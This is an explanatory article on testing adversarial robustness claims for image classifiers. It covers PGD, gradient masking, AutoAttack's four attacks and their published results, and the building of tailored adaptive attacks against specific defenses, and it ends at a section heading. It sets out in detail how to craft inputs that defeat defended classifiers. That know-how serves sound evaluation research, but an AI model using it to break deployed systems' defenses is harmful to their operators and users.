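# Standardized attack suites and tailored adaptive attacks in testing claims of adversarial robustness

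## What a robustness claim says and what an attack can show

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within stated limits, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-known one is an altered photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a faint pattern to the photograph and ran the result through GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts pictures into the categories of the ImageNet collection. The network classified the panda as a gibbon, according to the caption in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017). The pattern changed each value in the image by 0.007, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can store, and the two pictures look the same to a person.

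Researchers have since proposed many defenses, including new training methods, filters that clean the image before it reaches the network, and networks with random parts. Each comes with a claim that the defended model resists adversarial examples, and people usually test the claim by attacking the model. Some testers run a fixed suite of attack algorithms, such as AutoAttack, the best known. Others design an attack for the particular defense. How far to trust either kind of test depends on what an attack can establish.

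### The claim

"This model is robust" is too vague to test. The claim needs a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without a threat model, a claim is either impossible or trivial to refute. For example, an attacker with no limits can change a classifier's output from "panda" to "gibbon" by replacing the photo of a panda with a photo of a gibbon.

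For image classifiers, the limit is usually a perturbation budget, ε, which is the most that any value in the image may change. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the customary budget is 8/255. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels, three colours), and the attacker may raise or lower each one by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers have no reason to respect such a limit, but they defend it because it gives robustness an exact definition and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

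A white-box attacker knows the model completely, while a black-box attacker can only send it inputs and read its outputs. The field assumes a white-box attacker by default, following Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography (1883), which holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A defender may still keep a small secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random numbers that the model draws afresh for each input meet these conditions, but the design of the defense does not. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, but the reverse does not hold.

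With the threat model in place, the claim becomes a number. Take n test images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, and a classifier f. The true robust accuracy is

R(f) = (1/n) · Σᵢ min { 1[f(x′) = yᵢ] : every x′ within ε of xᵢ }

The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong. The minimum is taken over every image the attacker could submit in place of xᵢ, so xᵢ counts as a success only if the classifier is right on all of them. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) define robust accuracy this way in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They report that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that is right on 94.78% of unaltered images has a robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255.

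Nobody can compute the minimum by trying every permitted variant of an image, because there are too many. A single CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, each with up to 17 permitted levels, which gives something like 17³⁰⁷² variants. Mu and Lim (2025) point out in *Get Global Guarantees* that even a small greyscale picture of a digit can have more than 10²⁰⁰. Random sampling helps little because failures may be rare. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion. Testers therefore have to search for failures deliberately, and an attack is a procedure for doing that.

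### Projected gradient descent

Most white-box attacks build on projected gradient descent (PGD), which adjusts the image to increase the loss, a number that measures how badly the classifier's output misses the correct label. The network's weights, which training adjusts to reduce the loss, stay fixed during the attack.

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
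2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This gives, for each of the 3,072 values, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in that direction. Only the sign of the gradient counts, so all values move by the same amount.
4. Project: wherever a value has left the permitted range, put it back at the edge of the range.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, then check whether the classifier gets the image wrong.

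In symbols, with Π for the projection and L for the loss, each round computes

xₜ₊₁ = Π [ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) ]

Suppose one value in the image is 120 and the budget is 8, so the permitted range is 112 to 128. The random start puts the value at 125, the step size is 2, and the gradient points upward. The first step takes the value to 127. The second takes it to 129, which the projection cuts back to 128, and it stays there until the gradient changes sign. The attack on the panda was a single step of this kind, of size ε. Taking many small steps is stronger because the attacker recomputes the gradient after each one.

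Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. They also used it as a defense, by training a network on PGD inputs that they generated anew throughout the training. They then tested one such CIFAR-10 network in several ways, always with a budget of 8/255:

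| Test inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 87.3% |
| PGD inputs computed on an undefended copy | 86.0% |
| PGD inputs computed on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| One-step attack on the network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD on the network itself, 7 steps of size 2 | 50.0% |
| PGD on the network itself, 20 steps of size 2 | 45.8% |

Mądry and colleagues had some reason to think that the last figure was close to the lowest any attack could reach. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but granted that isolated points with higher loss could exist where gradients don't lead.

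That evidence concerns networks whose gradients are informative. PGD increases the loss by following its gradient, so it stops where the loss is flat, even if there are points with higher loss nearby. Gradient masking occurs when a defense flattens or scrambles the loss surface, which makes the gradients useless to an attacker but doesn't remove the adversarial examples.

It takes very little to mask a model's gradients, and designers often do it unintentionally. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. Multiplying every score by a thousand leaves the winner unchanged for every image, so the model has exactly the same adversarial examples as before. But the probability it assigns to its chosen class is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the usual loss to zero, and PGD has no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial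 Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published defense in roughly this condition. Its gradient vanished for almost every value in the image until they divided the scores by a constant, after which PGD gave a much more accurate reading. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) catalogues other causes: operations that have no usable derivative, randomness in the model, and computations so long that the gradient shrinks to nothing or blows up.

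### Upper and lower bounds

When an attack succeeds on an image, anyone can confirm that the classifier is not robust on that image by checking that the altered version lies within the budget and is misclassified. When an attack fails, the image may have no adversarial example or the attack may have missed one, and the failure alone doesn't show which.

The inequality follows directly. The images that an attack fools are a subset of the images that can be fooled, so counting only the former can make a model look better than it is and never worse:

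true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any given attack

Every figure in the table above is therefore an upper bound on the same unknown number. The 86.0% is not false. It is just a much looser bound than 45.8%, and the truth lies at or below the lowest figure that anyone has reached. (Only at zero does an attack settle the question, as with the ordinary network of Salvatore and colleagues, since accuracy can't go lower.)

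The bound can be very loose. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that tested only with the one-step attack and reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. But an attacker who can change every pixel value by 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and then no classifier can do better than guessing.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between the true risk and the risk measured with that attack. They contrast this with ordinary testing, where accuracy on a random sample of unaltered images is an unbiased estimate that becomes more precise with a larger sample. An attack result always errs by understating the risk, and only a better attack can reduce that error, however many images are tested.

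The same gap makes comparisons between models unreliable. Suppose one model scores 60% under an attack and another scores 55%. If the first masks its gradients and the second doesn't, the true figures might be 10% and 53%. More generally, Mu and Lim note that a ranking by attack results may not match the ranking by true robustness. Athalye and colleagues describe the underlying asymmetry, which is that a defender has to show that no attack succeeds, while an attacker has to find only one that does.

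A certificate approaches the number from below. Here a program called a verifier tries to prove, for a given image, that no permitted change alters the answer. Typically it computes limits on what the network's outputs can be over the whole permitted range, and the proof goes through if the correct class stays ahead throughout. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the proof succeeds, which completes the inequality:

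certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both lower and upper bounds for its networks, using AutoAttack for the upper one. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) warns that a verifier working with loose limits undercounts the robust images because it fails to prove that some of them are robust. The count can also drop merely because the designers trained the network with one method of computing limits and verified it with another. So neither low certified accuracy nor high accuracy under attack is conclusive evidence of how robust a network is. The two bounds come within a percentage point of each other on at least one digit classifier, but Mu and Lim find that a substantial gap often remains, and in the experiments of *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*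 (2025) it seemed to widen as the budget grew. Verification also takes a lot of computation and works best on networks built with it in mind, so most defenses have only an upper bound.

Testers can tighten that bound without extra computation by combining attack results correctly. Suppose a model correctly classifies ten unaltered images. Attack A fools it on images 1 to 4 and attack B on images 3 to 6, so each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%. But by definition, the model is robust on an image only if no permitted change fools it, and the two attacks together found changes that fool it on images 1 to 6. The correct figure is therefore 40%. In general, testers should take the worst result for each image and then average, instead of averaging for each attack and then taking the worst average.

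Carlini and colleagues recommend this per-input reporting, but note that in practice the strongest single attack often comes close to the combined figure. Croce and Hein's measurements mostly support this. For a network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 44.28% under the best of Croce and Hein's four attacks and 44.04% under all four combined. The gap was larger for another defense, at 31.19% and 29.35%.

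### Three kinds of test

People use "attacked a model" to describe quite different procedures, and the choice of procedure affects how tight the bound is likely to be.

In the simplest test, someone computes adversarial examples once, on some other model, and submits the same files to every system under test. This takes little compute, and two laboratories can repeat it exactly. However, the inputs exploit the flaws of the model on which they were computed. This is why the network in the table could score 86.0% on inputs from an undefended copy but only 45.8% under a direct attack. Uesato and colleagues describe a worse case, a defended model that lost almost no accuracy on transferred inputs but had a true robust accuracy of 0%.

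An attack suite is a fixed set of algorithms that computes new adversarial examples for each image on the defended model itself. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced, runs four attacks and combines their results for each input. The suite adapts to the image, since its versions of PGD shorten their steps when the search stops making progress, but it doesn't adapt to the defense. Apart from a variant for randomized models, its objectives and settings are the same for every defense, and evaluators can run it without understanding how the defense works.

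In a tailored attack, the attacker studies the defense, asks why existing attacks might fail against it, and changes the objective or the algorithm accordingly. Researchers usually call this an "adaptive attack", meaning that it is adapted to the defense, not to the image.

Carlini and colleagues argue that existing attacks with default settings are not sufficient, however strong, because their inventors tuned them on earlier defenses and a new one may well defeat them by accident. They consider an evaluation without tailoring "of very limited utility". A year later, Croce and Hein reported from their experiments that even papers that try to follow these guidelines can fail to evaluate a defense properly. They attributed this to the lack of a procedure that works without skilled tuning for every new defense. They offered AutoAttack as a minimal test and said that it was not the ultimate attack.

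The two positions are closer than they sound. A suite and a tailored attack both give upper bounds on a defense's true robust accuracy, and the lower figure is closer to it. A suite is therefore enough if no tailored attack would lower its figure by much. If experts have already spent months attacking a defense, one can look up whether they did so. It is harder to judge a new defense that has a good AutoAttack score but has not yet faced tailored attacks, because the suite may have missed adversarial examples that such attacks would find.

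## How AutoAttack works and what it found

Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack from four attacks that tend to fail on different defenses. The user supplies only the model, the labelled images and the perturbation budget.

| Attack | What it uses | Fixed settings |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | Gradient of the cross-entropy loss | 1 run of 100 steps |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | Gradient of the DLR loss | 9 target classes, 100 steps for each |
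| Targeted FAB | Gradients of the class scores | 9 target classes, 100 steps for each |
| Square Attack | Class scores only, no gradients | 1 run of 5,000 queries |

The attacks run in the order shown in the table. *Less Is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) explains that the suite drops each image as soon as one attack succeeds on it, so later attacks run only on the images that remain.

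### A version of PGD without a step size to choose

Ordinary PGD needs a step size, and a bad choice can make a model look more robust than it is. The attack also takes no account of how well the search is going. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss usually levels off after a few rounds, so running PGD for longer adds little. In their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), the step size depends on the progress of the search, by these rules:

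1. Start with a step size of 2ε. If the budget is 8, the first step is 16, which is enough to carry a pixel value from one edge of its permitted range to the other.
2. Make each move out of three-quarters of the new gradient step and one-quarter of the previous move, then project back into the permitted range as in PGD.
3. Check progress at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
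4. At a checkpoint, halve the step size if either of two conditions holds. The first is that fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. The second is that the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the highest loss found so far hasn't improved since then.
5. After halving, go back to the best point found so far and continue from there.

Suppose that 12 of the first 22 steps raise the loss. That is less than 75%, so the step size drops from 16 to 8 and the search resumes from its best point. The second condition deals with cycles, in which the loss rises for several steps, falls sharply and rises again. A search in such a cycle can satisfy the 75% rule forever without reaching a higher loss.

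The long first stretch lets the attack explore the whole permitted range in large steps, and the later, shorter stretches refine the best point. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy loss and on 35 with their own DLR loss. The average gain over the best fixed setting was only one or two percentage points, but the best setting for PGD varied between models, and a tester doesn't know it in advance.

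APGD lost mostly on models where PGD did best with a very large step size of 2ε. Croce and Hein suspect that these defenses distort the loss surface so badly that following the gradient closely doesn't help. PGD with such large steps would then work as a partly guided random search.

### Why the loss function matters

The loss mattered more than the step size. Average robust accuracy over the 43 models was 54.00% under APGD with cross-entropy and 48.53% under APGD with DLR.

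Researchers call the score that a classifier gives to a class a logit. Write z₁, z₂ and so on for the logits, and y for the correct class. The classifier turns the logits into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

CE = −log p_y

Differentiating with respect to the image x gives

∇ₓ CE = −(1 − p_y) · ∇ₓ z_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ · ∇ₓ zᵢ

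Each logit's gradient is multiplied by its class's probability, except for the correct class, where the multiplier is −(1 − p_y) and p_y is the probability of that class. If the classifier is almost certain of the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so all the multipliers are close to 0.

An image with logits (10, 8, 5), where the first class is correct, has probabilities of about 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. The multipliers are then −0.124, 0.118 and 0.006, which give PGD a usable gradient. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives (1000, 800, 500) and lowers the probability of the second class to about 10⁻⁸⁷. Networks usually compute in single precision, which can't represent positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the probabilities as exactly 1, 0 and 0, and all three multipliers become zero. PGD uses the sign of the gradient, which is then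 also zero, so it never changes the image.

Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) avoids this by dividing one difference of logits by another:

DLR = −(z_y − the largest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the logits (10, 8, 5), the loss is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = −0.4. For (1000, 800, 500), it is −200/500, which is again −0.4. The factor of 100 cancels for every image, so the loss surface and its gradient stay the same. Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change them either. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the classifier is right and is positive only when it is wrong.

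A loss that Carlini and Wagner proposed in 2017 uses only DLR's numerator. In the example it goes from −2 to −200, so it still depends on the scale of the logits, but nothing rounds to zero. On individual models it was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR. The attack picks a wrong class t and tries to raise its logit above that of the correct class:

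Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − ½(z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎))

The denominator has to change because t may be the third-ranked class. In that case, the old denominator would equal the numerator, so the loss would be −1 wherever that ranking held, with no gradient to follow. With logits (10, 8, 5, 3) and the third class as the target, the new loss is −5/6, and it changes as the logits change.

The attack runs once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image, which on CIFAR-10 means every wrong class. Croce and Hein compared these targeted runs with five untargeted runs from random starting points. The targeted runs gave a lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet, in one case by 12.48 points.

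### FAB and Square Attack

Unlike APGD, which looks for any error within the budget, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) looks for the smallest change that causes an error, whatever the budget. At each step, it treats the difference between the logits of the correct class and the target class as a linear function of the image. This makes the boundary between the two classes flat, so the nearest point on it can be found with simple geometry. FAB moves towards that point, with a pull back towards the original image, and keeps the closest misclassified image it finds. The attack succeeds if that image is within ε of the original.

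FAB estimates the distance to the decision boundary by dividing the logit difference by the size of its gradient. Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies both by 100 and leaves the estimate unchanged, so the rescaling that stops APGD-CE does not stop FAB. The original version needed the gradients of all the class scores at each step, which takes too much computation for a dataset with many classes. The targeted version needs only the gradients for the correct class and one target class at a time.

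Square Attack is a black-box attack. It changes a randomly placed square of the image, sends the result to the model, and keeps the change only if the scores move closer to a misclassification. It then tries another square, and the squares get smaller as the search goes on. Because the attack never computes a gradient, it can still make progress when a defense has made the gradients useless.

### The results of 2020

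Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 deterministic models, which always give the same output for the same input. The models came from recent research papers and classified images from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. AutoAttack measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one model. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8.

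In the one exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one. The published figure came from a variant of PGD that ran 200 steps from each of 180 starting points, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack. Some of the original evaluations used only a subset of the images, so chance may partly explain differences of about a point, but it can't explain differences of 30 points.

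The results also changed the ranking of defenses. Among the CIFAR-10 models at a budget of 8/255, the two highest published claims of robust accuracy were 68.7% and 66.9%. Under AutoAttack, these models scored 36.45% and 26.93%, both below the 44.04% of a network trained by the older method of Mądry and colleagues. One MNIST defense fell from 64.25% to zero.

The individual attacks sometimes disagreed widely. These are the results for one CIFAR-10 defense by Pang and colleagues (2020):

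| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 93.52% |
| APGD-CE | 89.48% |
| Square Attack | 35.82% |
| Published robust accuracy | 31.4% |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 0.00% |
| Targeted FAB | 0.00% |

A tester who used only APGD-CE would have concluded that the model was almost as accurate under attack as without one. The attack failed because of its loss, not its step size. Ordinary PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at about 86% whatever the step size, while PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss reduced it to below 2%.

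Targeted APGD-DLR was the most reliable of the four attacks. It was less than 12 points behind the best attack on every model, while each of the others was at least 59 points behind on at least one model. Its worst result was on k-Winners-Take-All, a defense where Square Attack did best and FAB fooled no images.

Croce and Hein changed the procedure for models with random parts. The gradient of such a model varies between runs at the same point, so they averaged 20 gradients before each step, a technique called expectation over transformation (EoT). They left out FAB because it stops at the boundary of the wrong class, where a slight random variation can restore the correct answer. Square Attack kept a change only if it helped on average over 20 runs. Cross-entropy was the better loss for these models because it keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class even after the first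 error, which leaves the image further from the boundary.

Croce and Hein tested nine combinations of randomized model and budget, and AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the published figure in every case. The difference exceeded 10 points in seven cases and 25 points in three. The largest drop was from 47.6% to 9.92%, although Croce and Hein had to estimate the published figure from other values in the paper.

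### How close the suite comes to the truth

For most defenses, nobody knows how far the true robust accuracy lies below AutoAttack's figure, but one of the MNIST models has a robustness certificate to compare it with.

Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained this model so that a verifier could prove its answers correct. Croce and Hein cite a certified accuracy of 93.32% at a budget of 0.3 on the scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so it overstated the true robust accuracy by at most 0.64 points, or 64 of the 10,000 test images. The published attack result was 96.38%, at least 2.42 points too high.

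Square Attack was responsible for most of this precision. It alone reduced robust accuracy to 93.97%, while the best of the three gradient-based attacks reduced it only to 94.88%. No other component did better than Square Attack on any of the nine MNIST models.

This is good evidence for one model, and a favourable one, because the digits are simple images and the network's designers built it for verification. Croce and Hein observed in 2020 that provable defenses could not yet compete with adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) on CIFAR-10 at large budgets, so most of the leading defenses had no certificate close enough to serve as a check. The exception among the 49 models offers some weaker support. An independently run attack that used much more computation gave 52.81% for that model, against AutoAttack's 52.84%. However, PGD and most of AutoAttack rely on gradients,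 so they may well miss the same adversarial examples.

### Which components matter and what they cost

Melis and colleagues measured what each component of the suite contributes. They tested 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on three adversarially trained networks and on a sparse network whose defense masks its gradients. The table shows the attack success rate for two of these networks as the team added the attacks one at a time, without random starting points. The last column counts every forward and backward pass through the model.

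| Attacks included | Adversarially trained WideResNet | Sparse network with masked gradients | Passes per image, WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 28.6% | 64.3% | 196 |
| + targeted APGD-DLR | 32.2% | 75.6% | 1,440 |
| + targeted FAB | 32.2% | 75.6% | 3,290 |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 86.5% | 6,683 |

On the WideResNet, FAB and Square Attack used more than three-quarters of the computation and found nothing new. On the other two adversarially trained networks, they gained at most 0.1 points. Random starting points and averaging over repeated gradient computations also made a negligible difference. The averaging result is unsurprising because these networks have no random parts.

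Melis and colleagues conclude that the two APGD attacks are enough for models that do not mask their gradients. But testers often don't know whether a new defense masks its gradients, and they run the suite partly to find out. Without Square Attack, the suite would have missed adversarial examples for 11% of the images on the sparse network. The MNIST results also support keeping Square Attack, which was the strongest component there even on models that the gradient-based attacks handled reasonably well. The case for dropping FAB looks better, since it added nothing on the sparse network either. But four networks and one dataset are a narrow basis for changing a general test, and in 2020 FAB was the strongest component on a few CIFAR-10 defenses.

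Most of the computation goes to the robust images, because the suite drops the others early. A single run of APGD takes about 200 passes per image, but an image that resists every attack also goes through nine targeted runs of APGD, nine of FAB and up to 5,000 queries from Square Attack. A more robust model therefore takes more computation to test. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged the total to be similar to the average computation used in the defenses' original evaluations.

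*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarizes AttackBench, a broader comparison of 102 attacks on nine networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. APGD was among the four attacks that consistently did best, although it needed more computation than one of the others, PDPGD. For each network, AttackBench plots robust accuracy against perturbation size, once for each attack and once for the best result that any attack achieved. An attack gets a high "optimality" score if its curve lies close to the best one. Because the score compares attacks only with the best results in the collection, it would not reveal a weakness that all 102 attacks share.

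In the same benchmark, APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in the AdvLib software library and 26% in another library, ART. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details of the code, like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Two laboratories can therefore run what they both believe to be APGD and get very different results on the same model.

### A minimal test that became the standard

Croce and Hein argued that AutoAttack should serve as a minimal test because it had performed well on all the models they had tried, without any tuning and with a moderate amount of computation. Researchers soon took up the suite. *AutoAttack* (Croce and Hein, 2020), the documentation of their code, lists later CIFAR-10 defenses alongside the original ones. For several of these, the published robust accuracy matches AutoAttack's result to the second decimal, presumably because the researchers who proposed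 them had run the suite themselves. The list also includes a defense with a published robust accuracy of 71.22% that scored 1.35% under the suite. AutoAttack has been the standard evaluation for RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, since October 2020.

Recent papers still treat AutoAttack as the usual measure of robustness, often describing it in stronger terms than its inventors did. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as "regarded as the most reliable robustness evaluation to date". *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which compares fast methods of adversarial training, and *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) both call it a standard and rely on it for their results.

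In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) consider it unlikely that masked gradients have inflated their results, because AutoAttack combines varied attacks, one of which needs no gradients. The results for the sparse network and for Pang and colleagues' defense support the general idea. But Square Attack, the gradient-free component, has a fixed number of queries, which may be too few, so it can show that a defense is weak and still overstate its robustness by a wide margin. When Croce and Hein doubled the number of queries to 10,000 and added ten restarts, the accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All fell from 20.44% to 8.0% (on a sample of 500 images).

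The name AutoAttack also covers several different tests. Croce and Hein switched to the targeted versions of APGD-DLR and FAB in August 2020, so the earliest figures come from a somewhat different suite. They also offer AutoAttack+, which adds untargeted attacks and restarts and takes more compute, and a version for randomized models that uses only two untargeted APGD attacks with averaged gradients.

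Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 2026) use the randomized version of AutoAttack as the main test of a new defense, which combines a network of coupled oscillators with self-supervised training. They report a robust accuracy of 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The randomized version lacks Square Attack, so they ran that attack separately, along with PGD at several strengths and adversarial examples from another network. They note that their figure is not directly comparable with those of deterministic models tested with the standard suite.

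Other researchers cut the suite down to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, reduced the steps from 100 to 40 and tested 2,500 images instead of 10,000. The paper argues that vulnerable images usually fail within the first few dozen steps. It tested all its models the same way, so comparisons between them are fair, but comparisons with figures from the full suite are not. Removing an attack can only raise the measured accuracy or leave it unchanged, using fewer steps tends to raise it too, and the smaller sample has a sampling error of about a percentage point.

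HEART is a software toolkit for test and evaluation (T&E), the formal process by which a buyer or regulator establishes how a system performs. Its guide *How to Simulate AutoAttack* shows users how to run an "AutoAttack" made up of ten configurations of ordinary PGD. Five take 10 steps with various step sizes, and the other five take 1 to 5 steps. The example omits the DLR loss, FAB and Square Attack, and its perturbation budget of 0.1 is more than three times the customary 8/255. The guide presents these settings as an illustration and encourages users to try other attacks. But if a test report names only "AutoAttack", readers can't tell whether it means this procedure or Croce and Hein's suite. The distinction matters because PGD with cross-entropy left Pang and colleagues' defense with about 86% accuracy, while the suite reduced it to zero.

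## How a tailored attack is built

Athalye and colleagues define a tailored attack as one that the attacker designs after the defender has fixed every detail of the defense. The attacker uses everything known about the defense and is limited only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defense, the attacker has to start again.

### The group studies of 2017, 2018 and 2020

In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a certificate. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the team broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training, and the team could not reduce the accuracy of either below the claimed level.

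Defenders then began to run tailored attacks on their own work. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defenses tested this way by their inventors rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defenses from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and found every one much less robust than claimed. They chose the defenses to illustrate different ideas and reported the results for all of them. Twelve of the thirteen teams confirmed the results, and the thirteenth didn't answer.

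"Nearly all" is a slight overstatement, since the case studies mention three defenses without a tailored test. But most of the inventors had tried one, and none of the successful attacks needed a new technique, so Tramèr and colleagues blame the method of testing. Defenders often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense, without changing it for the new one. Earlier attack papers may have encouraged this because they usually showed only the final attack and not how the researchers had found it.

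### The working procedure

Tramèr and colleagues followed roughly the same steps for each defense:

1. Read the paper, looking for reasons why the defense might be vulnerable despite the original tests.
2. Read the code to see what the defense actually computes.
3. Form a hypothesis about why the original attacks failed, and check it with a small experiment.
4. Write a loss that gradient descent could plausibly increase and that measures success against the whole defense.
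5. Choose an algorithm to optimize that loss.
6. Study how the attack fails, revise the hypothesis, and repeat.

One of the thirteen defenses uses error-correcting codes. Several networks each produce one bit of a codeword, and the defense assigns the image to the class with the nearest codeword. Its inventors reported 57% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) and nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, where an attacker can turn any image grey. The second figure can't be right, so the attack used to measure it must have been failing. The cause was in the defense's source code, which passed each network's output through a chain of exponentials and logarithms that almost cancel mathematically but introduce numerical errors that ruin the gradient.

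Tramèr and colleagues removed the redundant operations and switched to Carlini and Wagner's loss, which reduced accuracy to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts for each, and counted the attack as successful if it succeeded at any step of the search. These changes reduced accuracy further, to below 5%.

They also advise starting with plain gradient descent and adding complications only when it fails, because a simple attack is easier to debug. One detector accepts an image only if it passes two checks: noise must hardly change the prediction, and a few gradient steps must be enough to change the class. Its inventors had attacked it by optimizing a sum of four loss terms, which is very hard to do. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a high-confidence adversarial example and searched along the straight line back to the original image for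 a point that passes both checks. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%, and the detector caught none of the attacks.

### Consistent losses

An attack can fail because its loss is hard to increase, as with masked gradients, or because a high loss doesn't mean success. Let S be the set of inputs within the budget that defeat the whole defense, including any detector. A loss is consistent if, whenever S is not empty, every input within the budget that maximizes the loss belongs to S. Tramèr and colleagues frame this as a thought experiment, asking whether an attack with a perfect optimizer could still fail. They also state a stronger ideal, that a higher loss should always mean a stronger attack.

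For an ordinary classifier, Carlini and Wagner's loss (the largest wrong logit minus the correct one) is consistent because it is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Cross-entropy is not strictly consistent, because a correct prediction can have a higher loss than a wrong one. Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. The probabilities (0.36, 0.32, 0.32) give a correct prediction with a loss of 1.02, while (0.45, 0.55, 0) give a wrong prediction with a loss of 0.80. This mismatch rarely does much harm on ordinary networks, but complicated defenses can make it much worse.

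Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, another of the thirteen defenses, trains one detector per class to recognize images of that class. One version predicts the class with the highest detector score and rejects the image if that score is low. The attack in the original evaluation used the highest score among the wrong classes as the loss to maximize. Suppose the scores are (5, 2, 1) and the first class is correct. Changing them to (9, 6, 1) raises the loss from 2 to 6 but leaves the prediction unchanged, while changing them to (2.5, 3, 1) produces an error but raises the loss only to 3. Even a perfect optimizer would therefore select the first change over the second.

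Tramèr and colleagues picked a target class and maximized its lead over the other classes. Once it was ahead by a small margin, they maximized its score alone to avoid rejection. Repeating this for every wrong class reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%, with the detector set to reject 5% of natural images. In a second version of the defense, a separate classifier predicts the class and only that class's detector checks the image. A similar change to the attack reduced this version's robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

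The attackers had expected this defense to survive, and they stopped with its accuracy still well above zero. Doubling the steps to 200 and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point, and nothing in the defense's design suggested masked gradients. They considered a much stronger attack unlikely but noted that, without a certificate, the evidence for robustness remains empirical.

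An attack can succeed even with an inconsistent loss. EMPIR classifies inputs by a majority vote of three networks, two of which use low-precision arithmetic. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the three outputs, knowing that this was inconsistent with a majority vote, and accuracy fell to 1.5%. That result holds despite the inconsistency, but if the attack had failed, it would have provided little evidence that the defense was robust.

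### What to attack, and with which algorithm

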